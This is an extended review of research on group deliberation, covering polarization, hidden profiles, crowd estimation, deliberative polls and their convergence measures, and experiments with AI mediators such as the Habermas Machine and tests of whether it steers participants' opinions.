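Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, tested a case where the two explanations predict opposite results by bringing together equal-sized subgroups that favoured different sides of an issue. The subgroups should move apart if people mainly compare themselves with their own side, but closer together if people respond to new arguments, because each subgroup has reasons the other hasn't heard. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, the subgroups moved much closer together. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was much smaller.

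In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), Burnstein and Vinokur had already argued that social comparison was neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization, but that goes too far. Mendelberg points out that the argument theory did badly on their most value-laden questions, which were about capital punishment. She also cites a study of German men by Zuber, Crott and Werner (1992), which examined the content of discussions and found no support for the argument theory.

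If social comparison causes the shift in a group's average view, the new average has little to do with what anyone would want on reflection, because the same people would have moved further if the others in the group had held stronger views. If arguments cause the shift, each person has at least learned something, which many standards of improvement require. But even if everything a person learns is true, she can still move further from the attitude she would hold after full consideration.

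For example, suppose there are six good arguments for votes at 16 and six equally good ones against, so that somebody who knew all twelve would be undecided. Five supporters each know three arguments in favour and one against, a balance of two in favour. Between them they know all six in favour but only three against. After an honest discussion the balance is three in favour, and they are all better informed and more strongly supportive.

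Not every move toward an extreme is a mistake. Two people who have each read a different study supporting the same factual claim are right to become more confident after sharing what they read. Sunstein's *On a danger of deliberative democracy* (2002) describes experiments in which people became more extreme simply because they heard that others agreed with them. This can be sensible on a factual question if the others reached their views separately, but it is harder to see what the agreement of strangers adds when the question is what a person values.

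People may polarize even from repeating their own views. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others do so. Those who expressed their view repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups whose members picked up one another's arguments. Participants also repeat themselves when an AI mediator has them write an opinion, criticize a draft and then defend their criticism, so repetition could cause part of any later change in their views.

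### Sunstein's argument and the Colorado groups

In *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used these findings to argue against taking the benefits of deliberation for granted. He observes that groups move further in the direction they already leaned. A group that favours gun control will favour it more strongly after talking, and a group that opposes it will become more opposed. Sunstein asks whether there is any reason to think deliberation improves members' opinions if we can predict the group's shift from the opinions they started with.

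He expects the movement to be largest when members share a salient identity and when they meet repeatedly without hearing the other side. In some settings one side also has a built-in advantage. In Schkade, Kahneman and Sunstein's study of mock juries awarding punitive damages, it was easier to argue for higher awards than for lower ones. In 27% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as what its most severe member had favoured before deliberation.

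Sunstein thinks discussion among like-minded people can be valuable. In mixed groups, people often ignore members with low social status, who may need discussions of their own to develop a view that the wider public would otherwise never hear. But he worries about groups that stay closed to outside arguments.

In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested the argument outside the laboratory, and they published the results in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited about 60 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and formed groups of around six people from the same city. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to reach agreement on each. Participants gave their individual opinions anonymously before and after the discussions.

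The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Members of each group moved closer to one another, while the two cities moved further apart. *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (2014) also reports that variation fell within groups and rose between them.

An organizer who looks only inside each group will miss the second half of this. When groups are the same size, the spread across everyone has two parts:

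total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

Suppose one group of three starts at 2, 3 and 4, and another at 4, 5 and 6. The average variance within the groups is 0.67 and the variance of their averages is 1, so the total variance across the six people is 1.67. If the first group then agrees on 2 and the second on 6, the variance within the groups drops to zero, but the variance of their averages rises to 4. The total variance is therefore also 4, more than twice what it was before.

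The opinions were anonymous, so the Colorado result is hard to dismiss as politeness. But it doesn't prove that the groups moved away from their considered views. People in Boulder and Colorado Springs may have different values, and some of the growing gap could have come from people seeing more clearly what their values implied. Randomly dividing one mixed population into groups would be a stronger test. If the groups then settled on different answers according to the mix of opinions each happened to start with, people's conclusions would have depended on chance.

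### Information that never reaches the group

Real groups tend not to share everything their members know, unlike the five supporters in the example with twelve arguments. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), where groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. Only 18% chose him when the group had the same information in total but each member received only some of his good points, so that he looked mediocre to each of them.

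Researchers call this arrangement a hidden profile. A group discussing the voting age would face one if all five members knew the same two reasons against votes at 16, and each also knew a different reason in favour. Each member would arrive knowing two reasons against and one in favour, although the group as a whole would know five in favour.

They could easily finish the discussion without finding this out. Stasser and Titus later described the problem with a simple sampling model. If each person who knows something has probability p of mentioning it, and n people know it, the group hears it with probability:

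P(group hears it) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3, a reason all five know has an 83% chance of coming up, while a reason only one person knows has a 30% chance. On average, the group will hear about 1.7 reasons against and 1.5 in favour. The discussion would seem to confirm what everyone thought at the start, even if everybody spoke honestly and nobody was afraid to disagree.

Later research has supported the effect. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information.

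People can also be more persuasive when they offer familiar arguments. Mendelberg describes experiments by Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues in which the most influential members were those whose arguments overlapped most with everyone else's, regardless of how good the arguments were. In a simulated parole board, such a person could alone convert an initially sceptical majority about two thirds of the time. Kameda attributes this to people taking knowledge of well-known arguments as a sign of expertise.

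This makes it risky to accept a group's convergence just because its members gave reasons for it, since those may have been the reasons everybody already knew. On questions of value, a person's own experience is often what only she knows. If the person who has met a 16-year-old carer never mentions it, the others may settle on a view they would have changed had they heard about the carer. An AI mediator that reads every participant's text could show the group such a point, but a mediator that looks for common themes might leave it out because only one person raised it.

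### Why social influence spoils some estimates and improves others

In experiments on numerical estimates, unlike studies of political opinion, researchers know the right answer and can measure whether convergence brought people closer to it. Two prominent findings seem to conflict.

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. Each student answered each question five times. In some conditions, students could see the others' answers or the average answer between rounds. Their estimates then moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become reliably more accurate.

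This is a good example of agreement that overstates what a group knows, but it doesn't follow that the individuals gained nothing. Errors obey a simple identity:

average squared individual error = squared error of the group average + variance

Suppose the true answer is 100 and four people guess 60, 90, 120 and 170. Their average is 110. If each person moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 85, 100, 115 and 140. Every guess is now closer to the truth, even though the average is still 110 and nobody has learned anything about the subject.

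*Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that social influence can also improve a group's average estimate. Becker and colleagues placed people in online networks of 40 and let them revise their estimates after seeing the average answer of their connections. Where everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average moved toward the truth. Where everyone was connected to one central person, the average moved toward that person's guess, which helped only if the guess was good.

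The average improved because people who were more accurate to begin with revised their answers less. If the true value is 100, and one person moves from 100 to 106 while another moves from 160 to 130, their average falls from 130 to 118. People can produce this improvement without exchanging reasons, by averaging their own answers with those of others, as long as the more accurate people move less.

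In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018), more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires answered general-knowledge questions alone and then discussed some of them in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's original answers.

Differences in design explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. In Buenos Aires, people could explain how they had reached a figure, so a group could reject a wild guess instead of averaging it in. The groups also worked separately, so one group's mistake didn't spread to the others before the researchers combined their answers. The students in the 2011 experiment saw only numbers, and each group shared a single pool of them.

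The contrast with Becker and colleagues is harder to explain, since their participants also saw only numbers and the 2011 groups had no central member either. Sample size may be part of the reason. A dozen groups of 12 are enough to detect a large loss of diversity, but detecting a modest gain in accuracy takes much more data. The result also depends on how closely stubbornness matches accuracy on the questions asked, which could well vary.

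### How far the results apply to values

We can't check whether the people who are most stubborn about values are also the most accurate. The closest substitute might be how much a person has thought about the question, on which Mendelberg reports mixed results. In two-person mock-jury discussions, those who most enjoyed thinking hard gave more valid arguments and influenced their partners more. But such people also tend to hold stronger attitudes and resist arguments against them, even good ones. A discussion may therefore move toward its most thoughtful member's view without that member having considered anything new.

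Some evidence also suggests that social pressure matters more when the question is about values. Kaplan and Miller (1987), whom Mendelberg cites, had mock juries set compensatory and punitive damages. Exchanging information mostly drove their decisions about compensation, which depend largely on facts. Other people's preferences had more influence when the juries decided how much to punish the defendant. Mendelberg concludes that advocates should promote deliberation on factual issues and look for alternatives on issues of value.

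That recommendation is too strong for the evidence, which comes from studies of a few topics, mainly capital punishment and damages. The participants met briefly, and most had no balanced information to read. A group with a day to talk might get beyond comparing positions. Still, the evidence gives organizers another reason to examine convergence on values more closely than convergence on facts.

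Many of the polarization experiments also used groups that already leaned one way, because researchers needed conditions in which the effect would appear. These experiments show what happens when like-minded people deliberate, but not how often deliberation in general polarizes people. *Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts et al., 2023) reviewed research from several disciplines and found the studies about evenly split on whether it does. The effect looks weaker still in moderated forums. *The law of group polarization revisited* (Kim, 2026) found it in fewer than half of 453 combinations of group and issue, and *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) found that randomly assigned groups discussing the US budget did not follow the supposed law.

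Nearly all of these studies measure how far opinions moved. Myers and Mendelberg (2013), in *Political Deliberation*, argue that movement alone reveals little about the quality of a discussion, because manipulation and prejudice can change opinions too. A person may also learn a great deal and find that she was right all along, for reasons she hadn't known. If the keenest supporter of votes at 16 still answers 7 after hearing every objection, but can now explain why none of them outweighs what she cares about, the experiments would record no change.

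## Deliberative polls, where groups are not asked to agree

Most of the laboratory groups met briefly and had nothing balanced to read, and many had to settle on a joint answer. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, differ in all three ways. Organizers survey a random sample of the public and invite the respondents to an event that usually lasts a weekend. They send participants a briefing with arguments for and against each policy, then randomly assign them to small groups. Moderators keep the discussion civil, draw out quiet members and make sure the main arguments come up. Each group also chooses questions for a panel of experts with opposing views. At the end, participants privately answer the same survey again, and they never vote as a group or write a joint statement.

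O'Flynn and Sood document in *What Would Dahl Say?* that real polls often fall short of this design. About three quarters of the people invited don't attend, and attendees tend to know more than those who stay away. In two online polls, many participants hardly spoke. Organizers disclose little about how they write the briefings, and some participants don't finish reading them. Even so, people seem to do about two thirds of their factual learning before the small groups meet. A change between the two surveys is therefore an effect of the whole event, including the reading, not just the discussion.

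### Spread, polarization and domination

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), pooled 21 deliberative polls from Britain, the United States, Australia, China, Bulgaria and the European Union. The polls involved 5,736 people in 372 small groups. Most groups discussed several issues, and counting each group once for every issue gives 2,601 group-issue pairs. After converting all answers to a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, Luskin and colleagues calculated three quantities for each pair:

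homogenization = standard deviation before − standard deviation after

polarization = (average after − average before) × s

domination = (average after − average before) × r

Their "homogenization" means only convergence and doesn't imply copying or social pressure. In the second formula, s is +1 if the group's average started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below, so a positive result means the group moved toward the extreme it was already closer to. In the third, r is +1 if the group's socially advantaged members started with a higher average than the whole group and −1 if they started with a lower one, so a positive result means the group moved in their direction. Luskin and colleagues counted men, people with above-median education and people with above-median income as advantaged.

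On this scale, the five people who discussed the voting age would score 0.23 for homogenization. They would score 0 for polarization and domination, because their average didn't move.

The polls produced much less convergence than that. Spread fell in 59.5% of the pairs, but the average fall was only 0.013. For comparison, in a group of 20 whose answers range from 0.2 to 1, the standard deviation would fall by 0.015 if one of the lowest members moved up by 0.1 and one of the highest moved down by 0.1. Groups moved toward the nearer extreme in 45.4% of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with Sunstein's claim that deliberating groups predictably polarize. They moved toward their advantaged members in 45% to 49% of pairs, depending on the kind of advantage.

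This isn't because people kept their original opinions. The average participant's answer changed by 0.203, which would be 1.2 points on the seven-point scale in the voting-age example. Some of that change is because people often answer the same question slightly differently the second time. But those inconsistencies mostly cancel out in a group's average, and group averages still moved by 0.092, or about half a point on that scale.

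### What weak distortion can show

Luskin and colleagues infer from these results that participants mostly weighed the merits of the policies. If people had mainly been seeking approval, avoiding disagreement and deferring to confident speakers, groups should have converged, polarized and moved toward their advantaged members much more often than not.

Weighing reasons can narrow or widen a group's spread of views. It should move people toward the attitudes they would hold after full consideration, so its effect depends on where they started. Deliberation should bring members together if one-sided news and like-minded friends had pushed their views further apart than reflection would justify, and move them apart if they had all answered near the middle because they had given the issue little thought. Luskin and colleagues see no strong reason to think either influence is much more powerful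 than the other, so they expect weighing reasons to narrow a group's spread about half the time.

That 50% is an assumption, and the conclusion is sensitive to it. If social pressure narrows a group's views 90% of the time and weighing reasons narrows them 50% of the time, the observed 59.5% would imply that pressure drove about 24% of the pairs. If weighing reasons narrows views only 40% of the time, that share rises to 39%. If it narrows them 60% of the time, pressure need not have driven any. Nobody can observe full-consideration attitudes, so we can't determine from the data which of these rates is right.

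The three measures can also miss a bias that affects everyone. Suppose a briefing exaggerates how well informed 16-year-olds are, and one group's average rises from 0.45 to 0.60 and another's from 0.60 to 0.75 because of it. The first group has moved away from its nearer extreme and the second toward its own, so their polarization scores are −0.15 and +0.15, which average to zero. If everyone moved by the same amount, the spread within each group hasn't changed, so the homogenization scores wouldn't reveal the bias either.

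Errors in the first survey may also hide some polarization. A group whose members happened to answer slightly too high is more likely to start above 0.5, and its average will tend to fall in the second survey, which the formula counts as moderation. Errors largely cancel out among 15 people, so the effect is probably small, but the average move away from the nearer extreme was also small, at 0.022.

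O'Flynn and Sood discuss another way to tell whether people are approaching their informed views: surveying them several times during the event. Opinions should change less and less as people run out of new considerations. But opinions will also settle if participants have heard only one side and it has persuaded them.

The pooled polls are good evidence that discussion doesn't inevitably make people conform, but much weaker evidence that participants moved closer to what they would want on reflection.

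### When the task is to agree

Luskin and colleagues think three features of deliberative polls explain why they show so little convergence when some other kinds of forum show a lot. The most important for interpreting convergence is that organizers ask participants only what they individually think. If organizers ask for consensus, convergence becomes what psychologists call a demand characteristic, a response prompted by the task. A group that reports more similar opinions after a day of trying to agree may just be following instructions. Asking for any collective decision can have a milder version of the same effect, because members have a reason to join whichever side seems to be winning.

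Moderators also discourage people from saying before the end which policy they favour, and don't allow shows of hands. Participants can still say that a policy would have a particular consequence and that this would be good or bad, which in the cascade model corresponds to sharing their clues without revealing their choices.

Random sampling and random assignment to groups provide the remaining protection. They make it more likely that each group contains a range of opinions, so that somebody can answer a weak argument.

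These explanations are plausible, but comparing deliberative polls with other forums can't establish them, because the forums differ in many ways. To measure the effect of asking for agreement, researchers would need to give otherwise identical groups different instructions. Until they do, it seems sensible to discount convergence heavily when agreement was the goal. The mediator in the voting-age example drafted statements to win the group's approval and then asked for votes on them, so its five participants were asked for consensus and also received repeated signals of where the majority stood.

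### People who converge without deliberating

Deliberation may not have caused even the small fall in spread in the pooled polls. *Deliberative Distortions?* compares participants before and after each event, but people who answer the same survey twice might converge without attending an event. *Beyond Polarization* checks this with control groups in two large online polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta. The 2022 poll, on bullying and safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and 71 opinion questions. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants and 44 questions. For each poll, the researchers randomly assigned a similar number of people to a control group, which answered both surveys without reading the briefing or joining a discussion.

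The variance of the controls' answers fell on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 98% in 2023, with median falls of 6.8% and 5.8%. Chance errors alone wouldn't cause this, since they should move as many answers outward as inward. The controls may have answered more carefully the second time, which would reduce the error in their answers and so the variance. They may also have thought about the questions in the meantime.

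Among people who deliberated, the median fall in variance was 4.0% in 2022, smaller than in the control group, and 9.3% in 2023, larger than in the control group. Their results also differed much more from question to question. In 2022, disagreement increased after deliberation on 39% of the questions, compared with 3% in the control group. An organizer who saw only the participants' median result in 2022 might have credited the discussion with producing a little consensus, but participants would probably have converged slightly more without it.

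Answering the questions twice could account for more than half of the 0.013 convergence that Luskin and colleagues found. Variance among the controls fell by 6% or 7%, which is a fall in standard deviation of a little over 3%. For a group that starts with a standard deviation of about 0.25, that is a fall of roughly 0.008. The comparison is rough because the polls that Luskin and colleagues pooled used different questions and survey methods.

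### Who changed places with whom

A control group can show how much convergence to expect from retesting, but not what caused the rest. *Beyond Polarization* therefore also measures opinion mixing, which is change in the rank order of people's views. It uses Kendall's tau, a correlation that compares every possible pair of participants:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

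Suppose five people start with scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. In one discussion they end at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, respectively. All ten pairs keep their order, so tau is 1. In another discussion they end at 6, 8, 4, 5 and 7, respectively. Five pairs keep their order and five reverse it, so tau is 0. Both discussions produce the same five final scores and halve the standard deviation from 2.8 to 1.4, but people's views changed very differently. In the first, everyone moved halfway to the average, as simple conformity would predict. In the second, both opponents became supporters, while one former supporter became an opponent and another became neutral.

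People who deliberated changed places more than the controls did. In 2022, the median tau was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls, and participants had the lower figure on 97% of the questions. In 2023, the medians were 0.327 and 0.385, and participants had the lower figure on 93%. The direction is very consistent, but the differences are modest. The 2022 medians mean that about 38% of pairs reversed their order among participants and about 35% among controls, who only answered the questions twice, so most of the reshuffling would have happened without deliberation.

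Random answering also lowers tau. If tired participants had ticked boxes without reading the questions, tau would have dropped to about 0 and the poll would have seemed to produce a lot of mixing. By a rough calculation, the observed gaps would require about 15% of participants to have answered at random, on top of the rate among controls. That seems unlikely, since people who have just spent hours on an issue usually answer more carefully, but tau alone can't rule it out.

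Tau is least informative when a group has converged on a single answer, because of how ties are handled. Many people give the same whole-number answer, and *Beyond Polarization* breaks these ties with a small random amount for each person. If a whole group conformed and everyone answered 5, the random amounts would decide their final order, and tau would be about 0. In the voting-age example, no two of the five people switched order, but four of their ten pairs ended in ties, so their tau would average 0.6 instead of 1.

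Conformity within small groups can also look like mixing across the whole poll. Suppose one group starts at 2, 4 and 9 and another at 3, 8 and 10, and everyone moves halfway to their own group's average. The first group ends at 3.5, 4.5 and 7, and the second at 5, 7.5 and 8.5. The order within each group is unchanged, but two of the 15 pairs across all six people have reversed, so tau is 0.73. The published figures compare participants across the whole poll, so some of the extra mixing could come from groups each following their own majority. Calculating tau within each group would help to distinguish this conformity from mixing.

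Transcripts from a third event, with 617 participants at American colleges, suggest what moved people. A language model rated 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal under discussion and whether they gave examples or anecdotes. A group's opinion rose by about 1.6 points more on a scale from 0 to 10 where its average statement was one point more supportive on a scale from 0 to 2. The relationship was stronger in groups that gave more examples, and it held for people who hadn't spoken on the topic. New ideas made no detectable difference.

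This fits the view that people respond to reasons, but an anecdote can persuade because it is vivid rather than because it is a good reason. The event also had no control group, and participants may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing had already convinced them.

### Agreeing on what the choice is about

People can also come to understand a disagreement better without getting any closer on the answer. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are choosing between keeping the voting age at 18, lowering it to 16 for local elections only, and lowering it for all elections. They rank the options like this:

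| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Keep 18 | Local only | All elections |
| Ben | Local only | All elections | Keep 18 |
| Cara | All elections | Keep 18 | Local only |

A majority prefers keeping 18 to the local option, a majority prefers the local option to all elections, and a majority prefers all elections to keeping 18. Whichever option they choose, two of the three people would prefer a different one. Condorcet also discovered this pattern, which is called a majority cycle.

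The cycle disappears if Cara, who disliked the local option because she thought it would confuse voters, decides that it would at least be a step forward and ranks it second. The local option then beats each of the others by two votes to one. Each person still has a different first choice, but all three now rank the options as if they lay on a line from no change to full change. Each has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and they rule out majority cycles when the number of voters is odd.

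List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measured how close a group comes to this condition:

S = people in the largest set whose rankings fit one line / all people

Before Cara changed her ranking, the largest such set had two members and S was 2/3. Afterwards S is 1.

Across 13 issues in nine deliberative polls, S rose by an average of 0.101. The average rise was 0.134 on issues that had received little or moderate public attention, such as how Texas utilities should generate electricity. On three much-debated issues, including the future of the British monarchy, S did not rise on average. Agreement on first choices increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average, so a survey that measured only convergence would have missed the rise in S.

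People could produce the same pattern without thinking about the options, by copying the rankings of politicians they like. To test this, List and colleagues divided participants by how much they knew at the end. On the ten issues where this was possible, S rose by 0.147 among the better informed and 0.052 among the rest, and the better informed had the larger rise on every one. This suggests that learning mattered, although knowledgeable people may also be better at recognizing which ranking goes with which party.

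The line itself might also come from a shared source. In the electricity polls, participants could see coal as cheap and dirty, wind as clean and expensive, and gas as somewhere in between. If the briefing had presented the choice in those terms, everyone who read it might have adopted the same line and neglected other considerations, such as jobs. People who agree on what a choice is about may have worked that out together or accepted someone else's description.

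### Whether preferences fit reasons

Dryzek and Niemeyer treat a shared understanding of the options as one kind of meta-consensus, alongside agreement on which values are legitimate and which factual beliefs are credible. In a companion article, *The Ends of Deliberation* (2007), Niemeyer and Dryzek proposed that a fit between people's preferences and their reasons is another sign of successful deliberation. Two people should agree about what to do roughly as much as they agree about the considerations.

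Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, turned this into a measure called the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants say how far they agree with 20 to 40 statements about an issue, then rank a handful of policies. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their responses to the statements and another between their policy rankings. The pair's inconsistency is

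d = |correlation on statements − correlation on policies| / √2

which is the distance from perfect consistency when the two correlations are plotted against each other. Smaller distances give the group a higher index.

The index rose in 16 of 19 forums, which included citizens' juries and other designs. In the jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Queensland rainforest, it rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before deliberating, the 12 jurors agreed on many considerations but disagreed about the road. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this disagreement to misleading claims from both environmental and development campaigners. In a study in Uppsala, Sweden, the index rose in two deliberating groups but not in a control group that only answered the survey twice. It rose more in the group that had worked out its own rules for discussion and done mindfulness exercises.

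Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity should lower the index, because people would agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. That is true of groups whose preferences already fit their reasons, but not of groups like the Queensland jury. Suppose two jurors have a correlation of 0.6 on the statements and −0.2 on the policies, so d is 0.57. If one copies more of the other's policy ranking until the policy correlation also reaches 0.6, d falls to zero. The pair then scores as perfectly consistent, although neither juror has reconsidered anything.

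Other evidence makes this explanation less likely to hold in general. Participants answered privately, and in the Uppsala groups, pairs who still disagreed about both reasons and policies also became more consistent, which copying wouldn't explain. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the index could also rise if everyone unconsciously adopted an expert's way of seeing the issue, but they think this is unlikely when participants hear experts and advocates from several sides.

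An organizer can learn more from the index than from spread alone, especially when participants still disagree widely at the end. If the strongest opponent and supporter of lowering the voting age to 16 still disagree, but each now holds a position that follows from what they say they care about, they have probably made progress that no measure of convergence would record.

### What depends on where people sit

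These measures describe how a group changed, but not how much of the change came from the particular people in it. Esterling, Fung and Lee could isolate that effect at town meetings on the US budget deficit in June 2010. AmericaSpeaks brought nearly 3,000 people together in 19 cities and assigned them at random to tables of about ten, each with balanced reading material and a moderator. Some tables were by chance more conservative or more liberal than others, so the researchers could attribute differences in how people's views changed to who else was at their table.

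Participants moved in a conservative direction at more conservative tables and in a liberal direction at more liberal ones. But conservatives at conservative tables and liberals at liberal tables didn't make the disproportionately large shifts that group polarization would produce. People at the same table also changed their minds together on particular proposals in ways that their general ideology didn't explain. Those who found the discussion informative were more likely to accept proposals from the other side, with liberals becoming more willing to cut spending and conservatives more willing to tax the rich. An earlier event on health care in California produced similar causal results.

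Esterling and colleagues conclude that people were responding to arguments. Participants completed the final survey privately, so they had little reason to pretend to agree with their table, but private answers don't rule out sincere copying. The link with finding the discussion informative doesn't rule it out either, because people may call a discussion informative when it has changed their minds for any reason.

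Suppose random seating put two people with identical values, beliefs and opinions about the deficit at different tables, one mostly liberal and one mostly conservative. On average they would leave with different views, even if everyone at both tables argued honestly and listened carefully. If full reflection would lead both to the same attitude, at least one of them has not reached it, and neither can tell from her own experience of the discussion whether she has.

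## Experiments with AI mediators and AI-guided reflection

In the AmericaSpeaks meetings, people's views depended partly on who sat at their table. An AI mediator can replace these table discussions, so that participants learn about one another only through a single system. The best-known mediator of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. It ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that current systems have far surpassed, so the results are best read as a starting point.

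### How the Habermas Machine works

The experiments covered British public policy questions, including whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each participant spent five minutes privately writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words.

One language model reads all five opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank them, based on what that participant wrote. The machine then runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings as ballots. The voting rule compares the statements in pairs and prevents near-identical ones from splitting the vote.

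The machine repeats this process to produce a few winners, which the five people rate and rank. Their real rankings, counted under the same rule, determine which statement wins. Each person then privately writes a critique of it, and the machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write revised statements. The five rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the best revision. The full procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

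Both models learned from earlier groups, the first from statements that participants had rated highly and the second from participants' rankings. The system is therefore trained to maximize endorsement. It has no information about what participants would think if they knew more, and it doesn't check facts. If the firmest opponent of letting 16-year-olds vote wrongly believes that teenagers copy their parents' votes, the system's training does not particularly favor correcting her. A statement that worked around her mistake might win more support than one that pointed it out.

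The Habermas Machine is good at writing statements that people endorse. In 75 groups, one member was trained as a mediator and promised a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. In a 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues attribute most of the machine's success to its simulated election.

Participants also preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time. They might have liked it because they had worked on it, so the researchers showed another 50 groups some revisions that used their critiques and some that ignored them. These groups ranked the first kind higher. Participants' critiques therefore improved the text by their own standards, and participants were not just approving whatever the machine produced.

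### What changed in the groups

Participants also rated their own positions on a seven-point scale before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues summarized each group's ratings with an index of agreement:

group agreement = difference between the share who agree and the share who disagree

In the voting-age example, three people start in favour and two against, so the index is 60% − 40%, or 20 points. At the end, three are in favour and two are neutral, so the index rises to 60 points.

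Across the three main sets of groups, the index rose by about eight points on average. The index rises by 40 points when one person in a group of five moves from the smaller side to the larger, so the average gain equals about one such move in every five groups. In the first set, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

The index records only which side people take, so it can rise when their views move apart. If five people start at 3, 5, 5, 5 and 5 and finish at 5, 5, 5, 7 and 7, the index rises from 60 to 100 points, but the standard deviation also rises, from 0.8 to about 1. The index can also stay the same when views converge a lot. If five people move from 1, 1, 7, 7 and 7 to 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5, the standard deviation falls by two thirds and the index stays at 20. The eight-point rise shows that more people ended up on the same side, but their views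 may not have become less spread out.

Retesting doesn't explain the rise in agreement. In a comparison experiment, 372 people in 75 groups answered both surveys but rated one another's written opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement didn't change. This is also evidence against the simplest averaging models, in which people move toward others' views as soon as they learn them.

However, the comparison groups differed in more than the lack of a mediator. They didn't write critiques, so they did less work on each question, and nobody asked them to judge a shared statement. Readers can also see where the majority stands more clearly from a text written on behalf of the group than from separate paragraphs. The experiment shows that something in the mediated procedure changed people's positions, but the cause could have been better arguments, extra effort, a clearer signal of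 the majority view or a sense that the task was to agree.

An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. Tessler and colleagues suggest that private mediation may cause the convergence, whether the mediator is a human or a machine. But participants in those rounds had read one statement from each mediator, so the machine's could still have influenced them.

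Among rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32% and the minority in 20 to 26%. This gap probably understates the majority's influence. In a group split four to one, four people could leave the majority and only one could join it. If everyone were equally likely to switch sides, minorities would grow more often than majorities.

In groups with disagreement, the minority made up 29% of members on average. By a measure based on wording, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements and 0.36 in the revisions. So the text moved toward the minority, even though participants' positions more often moved toward the majority. This could happen if minority members felt heard by the group and became more willing to compromise, or if the majority had better arguments.

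Participants reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group in 30.1%. Yet in two thirds of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view. Some of them had presumably found better words for what they already thought, which is a benefit but doesn't bring anyone's views closer together.

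People who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further toward the rest of their group. Tessler and colleagues infer that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift, but people who had already shifted could equally have found the statement easier to endorse.

### Whether the machine steered people

For their final experiment, Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. This virtual citizens' assembly met for three weekly one-hour sessions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. On five questions they found some evidence that they did:

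| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but that could easily be chance.

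Separate groups' views might shift in the same direction because similar reasons persuaded them, or because they all read text from the same machine. Four of the five shifts were in directions the British left would favor, as one might expect if the machine had a left-wing bias. The shift on national pride is harder to explain that way. All the groups used the machine, so the assembly can't show how similar people's views would have changed without it.

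Tessler and colleagues tested for bias by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then placing it on a line from clear agreement with a position to clear disagreement. A group's bias score was the share of its statements on the "agree" side of its members' median opinion. If the machine was steering people, groups with higher scores should have had more members who moved toward agreement. The estimated effect was 0.11 (standard error 0.07), which is not statistically significant. Tessler and colleagues take this as evidence against bias.

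The estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. A biased machine might put 80% of its statements on the "agree" side when a fair one would have put 50% there. An effect of 0.11 would then move about 3 extra people in every 100, and an effect of 0.25 would move about 7. That could account for all of the shift on net zero and most of the shift on the minimum wage, but only about half of the shift on prisons.

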